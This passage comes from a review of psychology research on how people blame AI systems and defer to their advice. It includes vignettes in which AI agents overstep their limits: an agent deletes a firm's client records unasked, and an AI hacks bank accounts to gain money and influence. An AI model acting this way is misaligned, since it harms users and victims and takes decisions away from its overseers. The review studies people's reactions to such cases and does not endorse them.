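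In the third study, 282 people read about an armed humanoid robot with either more or less sophisticated abilities. During a military raid, in circumstances that were not fully clear, the robot fired its machine gun, and an injured girl later died. Participants rated the more sophisticated robot higher on agency (4.24 against 3.15) and blamed it somewhat more. They rated blame for the commanding officer and the robot's operator at about 5 out of 7, whichever robot was used.

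The table compares the experiments that reported average blame ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, for both machines and humans. The last column lists the humans whom participants blamed most in the version of each experiment where the AI got more blame.

| Experiment | What changed | Blame for the AI | Most-blamed humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joo, Study 2 | The AI gained a name, an age and hobbies | 2.36 to 3.03 | Programmers, 6.13 |
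| Dawtry and Callan, Study 3 | The robot was more sophisticated | 2.95 to 3.53 | Commanding officer, 5.02 |
| Sullivan and Fosso Wamba, death | The robot acted on purpose, not by accident | 2.93 to 4.35 | Developers, 6.13 |
| Sullivan and Fosso Wamba, minor injury | The robot acted on purpose, not by accident | 2.00 to 4.30 | Developers, 5.39 |
| Sullivan and Fosso Wamba, lost profit | The robot acted on purpose, not by accident | 2.37 to 3.57 | Developers, 5.46 |

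The wording of the questions differed, so small gaps between the rows mean little. But telling people that the machine meant to do what it did increased blame the most, while making it seem more human or more capable had a smaller effect. For the accounting firm, this suggests that a client's reaction would depend more on whether the client thinks the AI agent destroyed the records deliberately than on whether the agent has a friendly name.

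### Agency or experience?

Dawtry and Callan's results suggest that perceived agency matters more for blame, while Sullivan and Fosso Wamba's suggest that perceived experience does. In Joo's Study 1, both were associated with blame. The descriptions used in Joo's later studies raised both at once, so those studies can't separate their effects.

Much of the disagreement probably comes from the questionnaires. Sullivan and Fosso Wamba measured agency by asking whether George could remember things, recognise someone, reason and communicate. Everyone had read that he could learn, take commands and recognise faces, so people gave him high scores even when he malfunctioned (4.76 out of 7 in the first experiment). None of those four abilities has much to do with choosing to kill someone. But the experience questions included being conscious and having a personality, which people may well infer from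 a deliberate killing. The deliberate version of the first experiment also mentioned that it was unclear whether George felt remorse, which could lead readers to think about his feelings. This remark can't be the whole explanation, because the second experiment left it out and got the same result.

Dawtry and Callan's measure of agency included self-control and the ability to influence what happens, which are closer to what people look for when they assign blame. But their study couldn't have detected much of a role for experience, since hardly anyone thought the machines felt anything. Dawtry and Callan acknowledge that feelings might still matter for a machine that seems to have them.

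Kneer and Stuart came closest to isolating the effect of apparent feelings. The most advanced of their three robots differed from the middle one only in having quasi-emotions, and people did not blame it more. Together, the studies suggest that people will blame a machine that seems to know and control what it is doing, even if they think it feels nothing. It is still unclear whether apparent feelings add to the blame.

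### Results that point the other way

If a more humanlike mind always meant more blame, humanlike robots should get more of it than mechanical ones. Kawai and colleagues (2023), in *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots*, describe an earlier experiment by Hinds and colleagues that found just this when a robot failed at a task. (They also cite Kim and Hinds, who found that people gave more blame or credit to a robot that behaved autonomously.)

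Malle and colleagues found the opposite with a version of the trolley problem, in which someone can save several people from a runaway trolley by diverting it towards one person. When a humanoid robot chose not to divert the trolley, people blamed it about as much as they blamed a human who made the same choice, but they blamed more mechanical-looking robots more. Perhaps people expect a machine to do the calculation and are annoyed when it doesn't. If so, seeming less like a person would increase the blame.

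Ayad (2024), in *Attributions of Intent and Moral Responsibility to AI agents*, describes studies in which people appeared to judge an AI agent more leniently when it belonged to a human social network. Ayad examined whether this was because the agent seemed to have free will or a mind distinct from its programmers'. People may sometimes be as patient with a humanlike AI agent as they would be with a colleague.

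Findings also differ on whether harmful behaviour makes a machine seem to have more of a mind. Sullivan and Fosso Wamba found that it did when a robot hurt someone on purpose. Swiderska and Küster, however, found that people perceived less mind in a cruel robot than in a kind one, much as people dehumanise cruel humans. These findings are compatible, because the first study compared deliberate harm with accidents and the second compared cruelty with kindness. But together they make it harder to predict what people will think of an AI agent that has done something terrible.

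Studies that compare machines with humans give no consistent answer either:

- Maninger and Shank (2022), in *Perceptions of violations by artificial and human actors*, found that people blamed artificial agents less than humans for several kinds of moral violation.
- Meier, Wylie and Laham, in *Who's to Blame?*, found that blame depended on whether the agent had broken a norm, and that this worked the same way for humans and machines.
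- Research on driving points both ways, as the mock-juror study *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) notes in its review of the field.

These comparisons are only weak evidence about the effect of perceived mind, because human and automated drivers differ in many other ways. For example, people may sympathise with the human.

### From stories to real accidents

Nearly everyone in these experiments was judging a few paragraphs of text on a screen. They had lost nothing, and they couldn't ask anyone for an explanation. In several studies, the text also stated that Jarvis "knows this" or that George acted intentionally, so participants didn't have to decide the hardest question, which is whether a machine can know or intend anything. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how people assign blame once they accept that a machine has such states of mind than of how often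 they would accept it without prompting.

The descriptions also changed things other than perceived mind. An AI with a dog and a favourite film is absurd, and some participants may have guessed what the researcher was after. The name "Tay" may have reminded them of Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which became notorious for racist tweets in 2016. In Dawtry and Callan's stories, the word "autonomous" implies that nobody was steering the robot, which is a reason to focus on the robot whether or not it has a mind. Their description of the more sophisticated military robot also gave it less human oversight, so a reader could blame that robot more simply because a human had less chance to stop it.

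What companies should change depends on why people blame the system. If the humanlike description itself produces the blame, removing the name and hobbies should help. But if people are responding to real information about how independently the system operates, hiding that information would leave them less informed.

Most of the data are also old by the standards of the field. Joo collected responses in January and February 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and both fertilizer experiments were published in 2021. Dawtry and Callan submitted their paper in September 2023, but they wrote about robots and machines in places such as factories and hospitals. Since then, many people have gained daily experience of AI systems that hold conversations and explain their actions. That experience might make people quicker to blame an AI system, or more aware of how such systems go wrong. None of these participants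 saw a log like the one the accounting firm's client would see, in which the AI agent states in the first person what it is about to delete and why.

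## When the AI system is blamed, who is blamed less?

When an AI system chooses a harmful way to carry out a request, people blame the user less than if the user had made that choice. They still blame the system's developer heavily if they know the developer was careless. But when people learn that an AI system can't legally be at fault, they often shift some of the blame from the system to the user or the victim, so the company behind it doesn't receive all of that blame.

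### An AI that hacks bank accounts

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five studies with nearly 700 people in the UK and the US. In the basic story, a user named Henry Brown asks a popular AI system to "generate money quickly". The AI works out by itself that hacking is the most efficient way and breaks into hundreds of accounts at a bank. The bank and its clients lose millions of dollars.

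Participants rated each party's blame on a separate scale from 0 to 100, so they could have given every party 100. In the first study, 50 people rated the AI's blame at 78 and Henry's at 45. When they explained their ratings, they most often mentioned what each party had intended or could foresee (26% of explanations), followed by autonomy (20%) and norm violations (18%).

The later studies changed who chose what, and then changed who else appeared in the story:

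| Version of the story | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI | Blame for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| User chose the goal and the means | 87 | 47 | not in the story |
| User chose the goal, AI chose the means | 50 | 74 | not in the story |
| AI chose the goal and the means | 49 | 73 | not in the story |
| AI chose the means, developer tested too little | 36 | 68 | 82 |
| AI chose the means, text split it into two components | 28 | 70 and 79 | not in the story |

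Blame for the user, Henry, fell by 37 points when the AI chose the means. Much of that drop is fair, because asking an AI for money is much less wrong than ordering it to hack a bank. The text for the version in which Henry ordered the hack even called him "a malicious user". Carro and Lagnado changed Henry's conduct and the AI's autonomy at the same time, so the drop doesn't show that people blame a user less merely because the AI is more autonomous.

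In the third version, Henry never asked for money. He told the AI about his political projects and his hope of funding a campaign, and the AI concluded that money would increase its own influence. This AI was far more autonomous, but the ratings for both parties barely changed. Once the AI had chosen to hack the bank, people apparently didn't care much whether it had also chosen the goal. Henry still got 49 points just for talking about his plans, perhaps because people are reluctant to excuse the only human in the story.

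In another study, the roles were swapped, so an AI told Henry to make money quickly and Henry decided to hack the bank. Participants rated Henry's blame at 94 and the AI's at 26. In the earlier study, the human had received 50 for giving the same vague instruction, and the AI had received 74 for deciding to hack. People therefore blamed the human more than the AI for an equivalent contribution. When the instruction explicitly mentioned hacking, Henry's rating was about 87 whether he gave the order or followed it.

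All of these studies varied the AI's autonomy rather than how much of a mind people perceived in it. Carro and Lagnado didn't ask participants whether the AI could think or feel. The stories say that the autonomous AI "took the initiative" and "decided", which may have led some readers to see more of a mind in it, just as participants in the Corion experiments inferred feelings from autonomy. But people could have given all of these ratings by considering only who picked the method.

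### Adding a developer

In the fourth study, Carro and Lagnado added a developer that had not done enough security testing. Experts in the story said proper tests could have predicted the failure. Henry was now also at fault for leaving the AI unsupervised while he went grocery shopping, although the developer expected users to watch it. Participants blamed the developer most, and Henry's blame rating fell from 50 to 36 despite his extra fault.

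Carro and Lagnado conclude that adding another human party reduces the blame assigned to the other humans but not to the AI. The evidence for that contrast is weak. The user's blame rating fell by 13 points, which was barely statistically significant (p = 0.044), and the AI's fell by 5, which was not significant. But the difference between the two falls was not significant either.

The two studies also recruited different people, whose average ages were 38 and 46. The earlier text mentioned Henry's political campaign, while the later one left it out. In the very first study, which didn't mention a campaign either, Henry's blame was 45, so the developer's real effect on it may be smaller than 13 points.

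When Henry had ordered the hack himself, adding a developer didn't reduce his blame at all. In that version, the developer had discovered during testing that the AI could suggest ways to attack banks, and released it anyway to beat its competitors. Participants rated this developer's blame at 78 and the AI's at 49. For the developer that had tested too little, they rated the developer's blame at 82, which was not statistically different, and the AI's at 68. So people could blame the AI much more without blaming the developer any less.

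This is encouraging for anyone who worries that companies will escape blame by pointing to their AI systems, but participants knew from the stories exactly what the developer had done wrong. In practice, a client of the accounting firm might never learn that the vendor left out a backup check, and so couldn't blame the vendor for it.

### Splitting the AI into components

In the fifth study, participants read that the AI consisted of a language model, which planned the hack, and an "agentic tool", which carried it out. They blamed each component about as much as others had blamed the whole AI. Henry's blame dropped to 28, although his part in the story was unchanged.

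This study also has the problem of comparing separately recruited groups, but the drop is larger and differed significantly from the change in the AI's blame (p = 0.029). The drop again appeared only when the AI had chosen the means. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people spread responsibility across the components, leaving less for the human.

Real AI agents usually consist of several components. An incident report that describes the model, the tools and the memory separately may be more accurate than one that mentions only "the AI". But it may also make the user seem less responsible, even if it adds no information about what the user did.

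### When a human and a machine act independently

Henry had set the AI to work, but Meier and colleagues studied cases where a human and a machine each acted autonomously and both contributed to a harmful outcome. They ran three studies with 628 people, using stories about automated driving, medicine and military decisions.

In the third study, blaming one party more led people to blame the other less. A machine's fault could reduce the blame for a human, and vice versa. The path model of blame doesn't require such a trade-off.

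People don't always blame one party less when they can also blame another. Carro and Lagnado's participants gave the malicious Henry about 90 points of blame whoever else was in the story, but they blamed the Henry with an innocent request less when other parties appeared. This may be because people adjust their judgment more easily when someone's fault is slight or debatable.

Neither finding shows that a machine's fault protects the company that built it from blame. In the studies by Meier and colleagues, the human had acted alongside the machine but had not built or deployed it. A company that built the machine differs because the machine's fault may be evidence of the company's own. In Joo's experiments, the company's share of the blame fell only when people had to divide a fixed total.

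### When the AI can't keep its share

Jurors often have to divide a fixed total of blame among the parties, and an AI system can't be a party. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen and colleagues examined what people do with the blame they would have given to the AI. They recruited 199 US residents with at least a bachelor's degree to act as mock jurors. Before the study, participants learned to treat conduct as legally relevant fault only if it was careless, the harm would probably not have happened without it, and such harm was foreseeable.

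Each participant judged two of four stories. In "Data Loss", which closely resembles the accounting firm's case, the owner of an electronics store shares a server with a restaurant owner. The store owner keeps both businesses' files there without clear labels and ignores two emails recommending a free backup service. The restaurant owner gives an AI system the password and asks it to fix his slow website. The AI finds that the server is full, assumes that order records more than a week old are irrelevant, and deletes them without asking. Most of them belong to the electronics store, which loses $100,000.

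Participants first divided 100% of the fault among the victim (here the store owner), the user (the restaurant owner), the deployer (the company that developed the AI and offered it to the public) and the AI. Of the 190 people who passed the comprehension checks on both stories, 69 (36%) gave the AI some fault in at least one story. Many of them did so in only one of their two stories, so the AI received fault in 25% of all judgments.

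People faulted the AI most often in the two stories where the deployer had also contributed to the harm, "Data Loss" (37% of judgments) and one about a leaked manuscript (40%). They faulted it less often in the other two, about a fake kidnapping (16%) and a weight-loss plan (10%).

Some participants distinguished between the AI and the company. One gave the AI 65% of the fault for the lost data and declined to blame the company separately "since it wasn't directly involved in the deletion". Another gave the AI 35%, but noted that it could delete the files only if the deployer's settings allowed it. The first answer is what critics of "the AI did it" explanations fear. The second participant also blamed the AI, but still considered the company's role.

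Nguyen and colleagues then told participants that an AI system is not a legal person and can't bear fault, and asked them to divide the 100% again among the other three parties. They use "blame leakage" to mean fault that participants first gave to the AI and then moved to the user or the victim instead of the deployer.

### Two ways to measure the leak

We can tell whether blame has shifted to the wrong party only if we have a standard for how it should be divided. Three participants first gave the same answers about the leaked manuscript, assigning 10% of the blame to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. The table shows two possible standards for the second round, followed by each participant's answers in that round.

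| | Victim | Deployer | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round (AI: 15%) | 10 | 40 | 35 |
| Standard 1: deployer absorbs the AI's share | 10 | 55 | 35 |
| Standard 2: everyone's share grows in proportion | 11.8 | 47.1 | 41.2 |
| First participant's new answer | 10 | 55 | 35 |
| Second participant's new answer | 12 | 47 | 41 |
| Third participant's new answer | 25 | 30 | 45 |

Under full absorption, the deployer takes on all 15 of the AI's points and nobody else's share changes. Under proportional rescaling, the three remaining parties' shares grow but stay in the same ratio to each other. If the AI had a share of *a* per cent, each remaining share *s* becomes 100 × *s* / (100 − *a*). The victim's share rises from 10% to 100 × 10 / 85, or 11.8%.

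The first participant gave the AI's whole share to the deployer, so no blame leaked by either measure. The second divided it among the remaining parties in proportion to their existing shares, which leaked 2 points to the victim and 6 to the user compared with full absorption, but none compared with proportional rescaling. The third shifted blame to the victim and the user by both measures, and even cut the deployer's share from 40% to 30%.

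Measured against full absorption, blame leaked in 71 of the 97 judgments that had given the AI some fault (73%). It went only to the victim in 23 of these, only to the user in 31, and to both in 17. Measured against proportional rescaling, blame leaked in 26 of 95 judgments (27%). Nguyen and colleagues left two judgments out of this second count because they gave the AI all the fault, which left nothing to rescale. In both counts, they ignored deviations of up to one percentage point or a tenth of the AI's original share, whichever was larger.

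The two figures differ so much because many people behaved roughly like the second participant. Under the first standard, even someone who keeps the other parties' relative shares the same counts as leaking blame, unless the victim and the user had little or no fault to begin with. The 73% is the right figure for someone who thinks a company should answer for everything its AI does, much as an employer answers for an employee. The 27% measures how often people who blamed the AI became harsher on the victim or user relative to the company. Since only a quarter of the judgments blamed the AI, this happened in about 7% of all judgments.

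Even a small shift of blame to the victim can be expensive for them. Where a court reduces compensation by the victim's share of the fault, the third participant's change from 10% to 25% would cut the compensation for a $100,000 loss from $90,000 to $75,000.

However, the stories may have made it unusually easy to blame the victims. Nguyen and colleagues wrote all four so that the victim had contributed to the harm, for example by ignoring advice about backups. The accounting firm's clients did nothing careless, so the AI's share of the blame would more likely shift to the engineer or the firm than to them.

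The experiment also had no comparison group that divided the fault among three parties from the beginning. Real jurors would do that, because the AI would never appear on their form. We therefore can't tell whether blaming the AI first reduces the company's final share of the fault.

### A weak link with perceived mind

Nguyen and colleagues also asked participants about the AI systems they use themselves, such as ChatGPT. Participants rated how far these systems can make plans and control themselves (agency) and feel pain and pleasure (experience). Those who saw more of a mind in their own AI systems assigned hardly any more fault to the AI in the stories than other participants did. The correlation with fault was 0.12 for perceived agency and 0.11 for experience, and either could be due to chance. Both correlations were at least three times as large in Joo's first study.

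The brief questionnaire may explain part of the gap. It had only two questions on each dimension, and answers to the two agency questions were not very consistent (a reliability of 0.60, where 1 would be perfect). Inconsistent measures make correlations look weaker than they are, but correcting for this would raise the 0.12 only to about 0.15. Two thirds of participants answered zero to both experience questions, which left too little variation to detect correlations easily.

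The more important difference is probably that Joo's participants rated the mind of the AI that had caused the harm, whereas these participants rated the chatbots they use every day. A person can believe that ChatGPT has no self-control and still think that the AI in "Data Loss" acted on its own initiative. The legal training may also have led people to think more about carelessness and foreseeability than about minds.

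The result therefore counts against the idea that a general tendency to see minds in AI makes someone much more likely to blame it. It doesn't refute the experiments that changed the description of a particular system and found that people blamed it more. Nguyen and colleagues did not test whether people who see more of a mind in AI blame the company less.

### The nearest human

People can also overlook a company's part in an accident without blaming the machine at all. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how a human operator can be held responsible for an accident despite having had only limited control over an automated system. Elish calls such an operator a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. Elish developed the idea from cases such as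 the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, where news reports focused on operators who had been working with misleading instruments.

In one of Elish's cases, a self-driving test car running Uber's software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in March 2018 as she walked her bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver sat behind the wheel to monitor the system and take over in an emergency. Within days, the city's police chief told a reporter that Uber would probably not be at fault, and did not rule out charges against the driver.

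Two months after the crash, federal investigators wrote in a preliminary report that the software had failed to recognise Herzberg as a pedestrian. Uber's system had also switched off the car's built-in safety features, including automatic brakes that might have stopped it in time. But when Elish wrote about the crash, it was the driver who faced possible criminal charges.

The NTSB, the US agency that investigated the crash, later concluded that the probable cause was the driver's failure to watch the road, because she had been looking at her phone throughout the trip. It also found that Uber had contributed by assessing risk poorly, supervising its drivers weakly, and not adequately guarding against the complacency that sets in when people monitor a machine that usually works. Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019) quotes the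 agency's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, calling the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by the company.

The driver deserved some of the blame, because her job was to watch the road and she could have done it. But Uber had given her a job that people are known to do badly, since attention drifts when a machine does nearly all the work. The police chief first thought Uber was probably not at fault, but the full investigation found fault with both the driver and the company.

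An experiment with almost 5,000 people suggests that the public also tends to focus on the human driver. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars* reports that people who read about accidents in which a human and an automated system shared the driving blamed the human more when both had made mistakes. But in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021), 198 people read about mistakes by a single driver, either human or machine, and blamed the machine more. People may judge a machine harshly when it drives alone but blame the human more when one shares the driving. This is only a guess, because the two experiments used different stories.

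Not every accident with an automated machine produces a moral crumple zone. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and a newspaper headline attributed them to a "Computer Mistake". Elish points out that the operators could not see the malfunction. The accidents also became public only after months of inquiries had found the manufacturer at fault. After the crash in Tempe, people could watch a video of the distracted driver within days but had to wait much longer to learn about the software.

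## Do people give more weight to the decisions of an AI system that seems to have a mind?

People follow an AI system's advice more when they think it is intelligent, but apparently not when they think it is conscious. Most people want a human to make moral decisions, and giving a machine apparent feelings has done little to change that. The fourth link in the chain therefore seems to hold mainly for the aspects of perceived mind that resemble competence.

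### The weight of advice

To measure how much influence advice has, psychologists can ask people for an estimate, show them an adviser's estimate and let them revise their own. The weight of advice is how far they move, as a share of the distance to the advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose the engineer at the accounting firm guesses that a clean-up will free 40 gigabytes. The AI agent's estimate is 60, and the engineer settles on 50. The weight is (50 − 40) / (60 − 40), or 0.5. It would be 0 if the engineer had stuck to 40, and 1 if the engineer had adopted the agent's figure. If the agent had also said 40, the formula would require dividing by zero, and nobody could tell whether the engineer had listened.

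A high weight isn't necessarily a mistake. If the agent can measure the folders and the engineer is only guessing, the weight should be close to 1. The number also doesn't reveal why the engineer moved, and there are at least three possible reasons:

- **Competence.** The engineer thinks the agent is good at estimating file sizes. In that case, evidence of its accuracy should matter and a friendly persona shouldn't.
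- **Mind.** The engineer responds to the agent as to a thinking or feeling colleague. Signs of a mind should then raise the weight even if they say nothing about accuracy.
- **Blame.** The engineer wants to be able to say later that the figure came from the agent. People should then defer more when someone could hold them to account for the result.

### Intelligence and consciousness

In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) studied the first two reasons with 410 US adults in July and August 2024. Each participant answered 40 questions about which of two countries, such as Colombia and Germany, had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, they saw "ChatGPT's choice" and could change their own. The advice actually came from people who had answered the same questions earlier, which let the researchers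 control its accuracy.

Each question had only two possible answers, so the weight a participant gave to contradicting advice was 1 if they switched and 0 if they didn't. Participants switched on 58% of the questions where the advice contradicted them, for an average weight of 0.58. Switching made them no more accurate, because the advice was right about as often as their first answers (62.5% against 62.7%).

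Before or after this task, participants rated ChatGPT's consciousness and 20 other mental capacities from 1 to 100. Ten of the 20 were about intelligence, such as knowing, remembering, planning and deciding, and ten were about experience, such as happiness, fear and guilt. The average rating was 59 for intelligence and 12 for experience. 43% of participants gave consciousness the lowest possible score.

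People who rated ChatGPT as more intelligent switched to its advice more often. Among those who thought it felt almost nothing, an intelligence rating ten points higher was associated with a switching rate about three percentage points higher. People who rated its capacity for experience higher switched slightly less often.

People's ratings of how conscious ChatGPT was had a correlation of −0.10 with advice-taking, which is close to zero. In a Bayesian analysis, Colombatto and colleagues found that the results were roughly 50 times more likely if there was no correlation than if there was a positive one. They suggest that the consciousness ratings may combine the opposite effects of intelligence and experience, since people who thought ChatGPT was conscious tended to rate it higher on both.

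Participants who thought ChatGPT was more conscious said they trusted its advice more in general (a correlation of 0.25), but they didn't follow it more. This only partly fits the suggestion by Butlin and Lappas (2025), in *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research*, that people who believe an AI system is conscious could trust it more and so rely on it more, for instance by following its suggestions.

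Colombatto and colleagues suggest that apparent feelings may put people off because an emotional AI can seem volatile or biased. Comșa (2026), in *AI and Consciousness*, similarly interprets the result as a possible loss of trust in something whose humanlike traits may come with humanlike flaws.

People who often used companion apps such as Replika rated ChatGPT as more conscious and also took less of its advice. Some other difference between these users and other people may explain both. Colombatto and colleagues measured people's beliefs but didn't change them, so the study can't show that believing a chatbot has feelings makes people take less of its advice.

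The intelligence result is also hard to interpret because the analysis combined different attributes into one score. "Knowing" and "memory" are nearly the same as being good at geography questions, while "deciding" and "planning" are closer to perceived agency. For questions such as whether Colombia has more people than Germany, perceived competence seems the more likely explanation, but the study can't separate its effect from that of seeming to think deliberately.

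The task may matter as well. Comparing two populations doesn't require a sympathetic adviser, and Colombatto and colleagues acknowledge that apparent emotions could have more influence when the advice is about relationships or mental health.

### A self-driving car called Iris

An older experiment is often cited as evidence that people trust humanlike machines more. In *The Mind in the Machine*, Waytz, Heafner and Epley (2014) put 100 people in a driving simulator. One group drove an ordinary car, a second had a car that could control its own steering and speed, and a third had the same self-driving car with a name (Iris), a gender and a recorded human voice. An experimenter read the second group much the same script that Iris spoke to the third.

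On a scale from 0 to 10, participants rated the mind of the ordinary car at 2.6, the nameless self-driving car at 5.9 and the self-driving car named Iris at 7.3. They also trusted Iris the most, on a combined measure. But the four questions about mind asked how intelligent the car was and how well it could sense its surroundings, foresee events and plan a route. A participant could rate a car highly on all four just because they thought it was a good self-driving car.

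Participants did not report significantly more trust in Iris than in the nameless self-driving car. But when another vehicle hit them near the end of the drive, in a crash that was almost impossible to avoid, the people with Iris stayed calmer. Waytz and colleagues measured this by recording heart rate and by having students watch videos and judge how startled each driver looked.

Staying calm in a crash may be a sign of trust, but it isn't the same as deferring to the car, since a pleasant voice might relax someone who would still grab the wheel. The experimenter also suggested when to turn on the self-driving features, so using them wasn't a free choice. General Motors, which had an interest in making people comfortable with such cars, partly funded the research.

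Participants also blamed Iris, its designers and its manufacturer less than they blamed the nameless car and its makers. The other vehicle had clearly caused the crash, and Waytz and colleagues had predicted that people would be slower to fault a driver they thought competent. In other experiments, a humanlike description increased blame. Both results would make sense if people blame a machine that seems to have a mind more for its own mistakes but less for somebody else's.

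### Liking advice without following it

The trust people say they have in an adviser can differ from the trust they show in their behaviour. Colombatto and colleagues cite an earlier study by Kulms and Kopp, in which a humanlike appearance affected reported trust more than behaviour, which depended more on whether the advice was accurate.

*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) found a similar gap in a newer experiment with real conversations. Participants decided how much money to give to charity after chatting with a language model, chatting with a human or getting no advice. They preferred the language model's advice, but donations did not differ between the three groups. Unlike the participants it advised, the model donated the full £97 in all 20 attempts when the researchers gave it the same decision.

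The researchers also asked participants whether they thought their adviser was a human or a language model. Among those who thought it was a human, the results were the same apart from three questionnaire items, including how much the advice had changed their mind. Since these people preferred the AI's advice while thinking it came from a human, the preference probably had more to do with what the model wrote than with beliefs about machine minds.

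### Decisions about life and death

In *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*, Bigman and Gray (2018) ran nine studies, with participants from the US and Canada, on letting machines decide matters such as who goes free or who gets surgery, rather than only give advice. In most of the studies, people read about either a human or a machine making a decision and rated, from 1 to 5, how acceptable it was for that decision-maker to have the job of making it.

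| Decision | Human decides | Machine decides |
|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving | 4.33 | 2.80 |
| Whether to grant parole | 3.42 | 1.80 |
| A drone strike that kills four children | 2.97 | 1.69 |
| Risky surgery on a child, who dies | 2.81 | 1.91 |
| Risky surgery on a child, who recovers | 3.43 | 2.71 |

People preferred the human every time, even when the machine's decision turned out well. They found it about as acceptable for a doctor to choose the surgery that killed the child as for a machine to choose the surgery that cured him. (This is a rough comparison, because the two ratings come from separate studies with slightly different descriptions.)

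Participants also saw less agency, and far less experience, in the machines than in the humans. These differences in perceived mind statistically accounted for some or all of the preference for a human. If they cause the preference, people should find a machine more acceptable as a decision-maker when it seems to have more of a mind.

Bigman and Gray tested this with HealthComp, the fictional computer that decided on the child's surgery. Some participants heard it speak in a flat voice and say it had no emotions, while others heard an expressive voice say it could feel. The expressive version raised perceived experience from 1.14 to 1.95. Acceptability rose only from 2.29 to 2.43, which could be due to chance. Bigman and Gray suspect that the apparent feelings made HealthComp more acceptable in one way but also unsettled people, so the two effects cancelled out. The test was weak in any case,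 because even the expressive HealthComp scored below 2 out of 5 for experience.

Evidence of skill made more difference. When participants had to choose between a doctor and HealthComp, and both had a success rate of 75%, only 7% chose HealthComp. When HealthComp's success rate was 95%, 72% chose it. But the higher success rate made no detectable difference when separate groups each rated just one decision-maker, even though the text mentioned that doctors succeed 75% of the time on average.

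Another 100 people could choose HealthComp, the doctor, or the doctor with advice from HealthComp. Of these, 4 wanted HealthComp to decide, 32 wanted the doctor to decide alone, and 64 wanted the doctor to decide after hearing HealthComp's recommendation. Most people were therefore willing to give its advice some weight, as long as a human made the final decision.

Experiments on self-driving cars give slightly more support to the idea that a perceived mind helps. In some of this research, people judge these cars more harshly than human drivers. *Humans, machines, and double standards* (2023) describes a study by Young and Monroe (2019) that tried to narrow this gap by presenting a car's decision as the product of thoughts and feelings. People then seemed to react less negatively to the decision, and the difference in blame between the car and a human driver shrank.

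*Humans, machines, and double standards* reports a similar result. Participants judged crashes in which a car had to sacrifice either its passenger or the pedestrians in its path. They found the car's choice easier to justify when the text named the car "Alina" and described it as having mental states, but they still judged human drivers more favourably.

These descriptions combined thoughts with feelings, and in Alina's case with a name, so we can't tell which of them helped. Participants also judged decisions the car had already made, and someone who forgives a terrible decision might still refuse to ride in the car.

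### Competence, mind or blame?

Competence has the best support of the three reasons to defer. When Bigman and Gray changed only the machine's success rate, the share of people who chose it went from a small minority to a large majority. Colombatto and colleagues found that people who thought ChatGPT was intelligent followed its advice more. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from earlier research, which suggests that trust in AI depends less on warmth than on whether the system seems coherent and predictable.

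But people often can't check whether an AI system is competent. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) cites an analysis by Biermann and colleagues that treats algorithmic advice as a "credence good", whose quality the buyer can't observe. Users then go by surface cues such as professional language and a confident tone. At the accounting firm, "I will delete the archive folder, since it is large and unused" sounds well researched, so the engineer may assume the agent checked whether the folder mattered.

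A perceived mind could therefore increase deference indirectly, by making a system look more competent than it is. That would explain why Iris did well on questions about being smart and planning ahead. If so, companies could affect deference through how they describe their products. In an experiment with 470 people, Kim, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) found that a short video presenting language models as companions changed which mental capacities people saw in the models (*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*). People might follow a model's factual advice more if such a video makes it seem to reason and remember, but Colombatto and colleagues' results give no reason to expect this if the video mainly makes it seem more emotional.

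There is little evidence that perceiving a mind in an AI system, apart from competence, affects how much weight people give its decisions. Most of that evidence comes from moral judgments about self-driving cars. Giving HealthComp feelings did not make it more acceptable.

People defer to AI systems even when they have no blame to avoid. Nobody was going to hold Colombatto's participants accountable for a wrong answer about Colombia, and they still switched answers more than half the time. The motive to avoid blame could be stronger at work. In Carro and Lagnado's story about the hacked bank, people blamed the user much less when the AI chose the method, though his request was also more innocent in that version. Someone who expects such leniency has a reason to let the AI choose. To test whether people defer for that reason, researchers would have to vary whether participants are held accountable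 for the outcome while keeping the advice the same.

The weight of advice is also of limited use for studying AI agents, because it requires the person to make a first estimate. The engineer who told the agent to free some disk space never guessed which folder to delete. The engineer left that choice to the agent, and so gave its decision full weight without comparing it with anything. Leaving the choice to the agent in this way is a matter of supervision as much as of trust.

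### Systems that seem to have their own aims

An adviser should be less persuasive if it seems to want something for itself. People discount a salesperson's recommendations, and they might discount an AI system's too if they thought it had its own agenda. None of the advice experiments above tested this directly, because ChatGPT had no apparent stake in questions such as the population of Colombia.

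The indirect evidence suggests that people would be wary. In the Corion experiments, reading about an autonomous AI made people see AI as slightly more threatening. Pauketat and colleagues also cite research in which people resisted AI partly because they saw it as opaque and autonomous, and other work in which people trusted emotion-aware chatbots more when they felt in control of them. If so, the second and fourth links in the chain work against each other, because the more a system seems self-directed and beyond control, the less willing people may be to let it decide.

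That may depend on what the system seems to want. Pauketat and colleagues mention an experiment with the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. People trusted robots that expressed moral values more than robots that expressed emotions. An AI system that appears to have aims might therefore gain trust if those aims seem decent.

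When an AI system is a commercial product, people may also suspect the aims of the company that sells it. Suppose the accounting firm's agent recommends buying more storage from the company that sells the agent. The engineer might think that the agent wants the firm to spend more, or that the vendor built it to sell storage. Either belief is a reason to discount the advice, but only the second would lead the engineer to question the vendor.

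## Does seeing AI as opaque and self-directed weaken human control over it?

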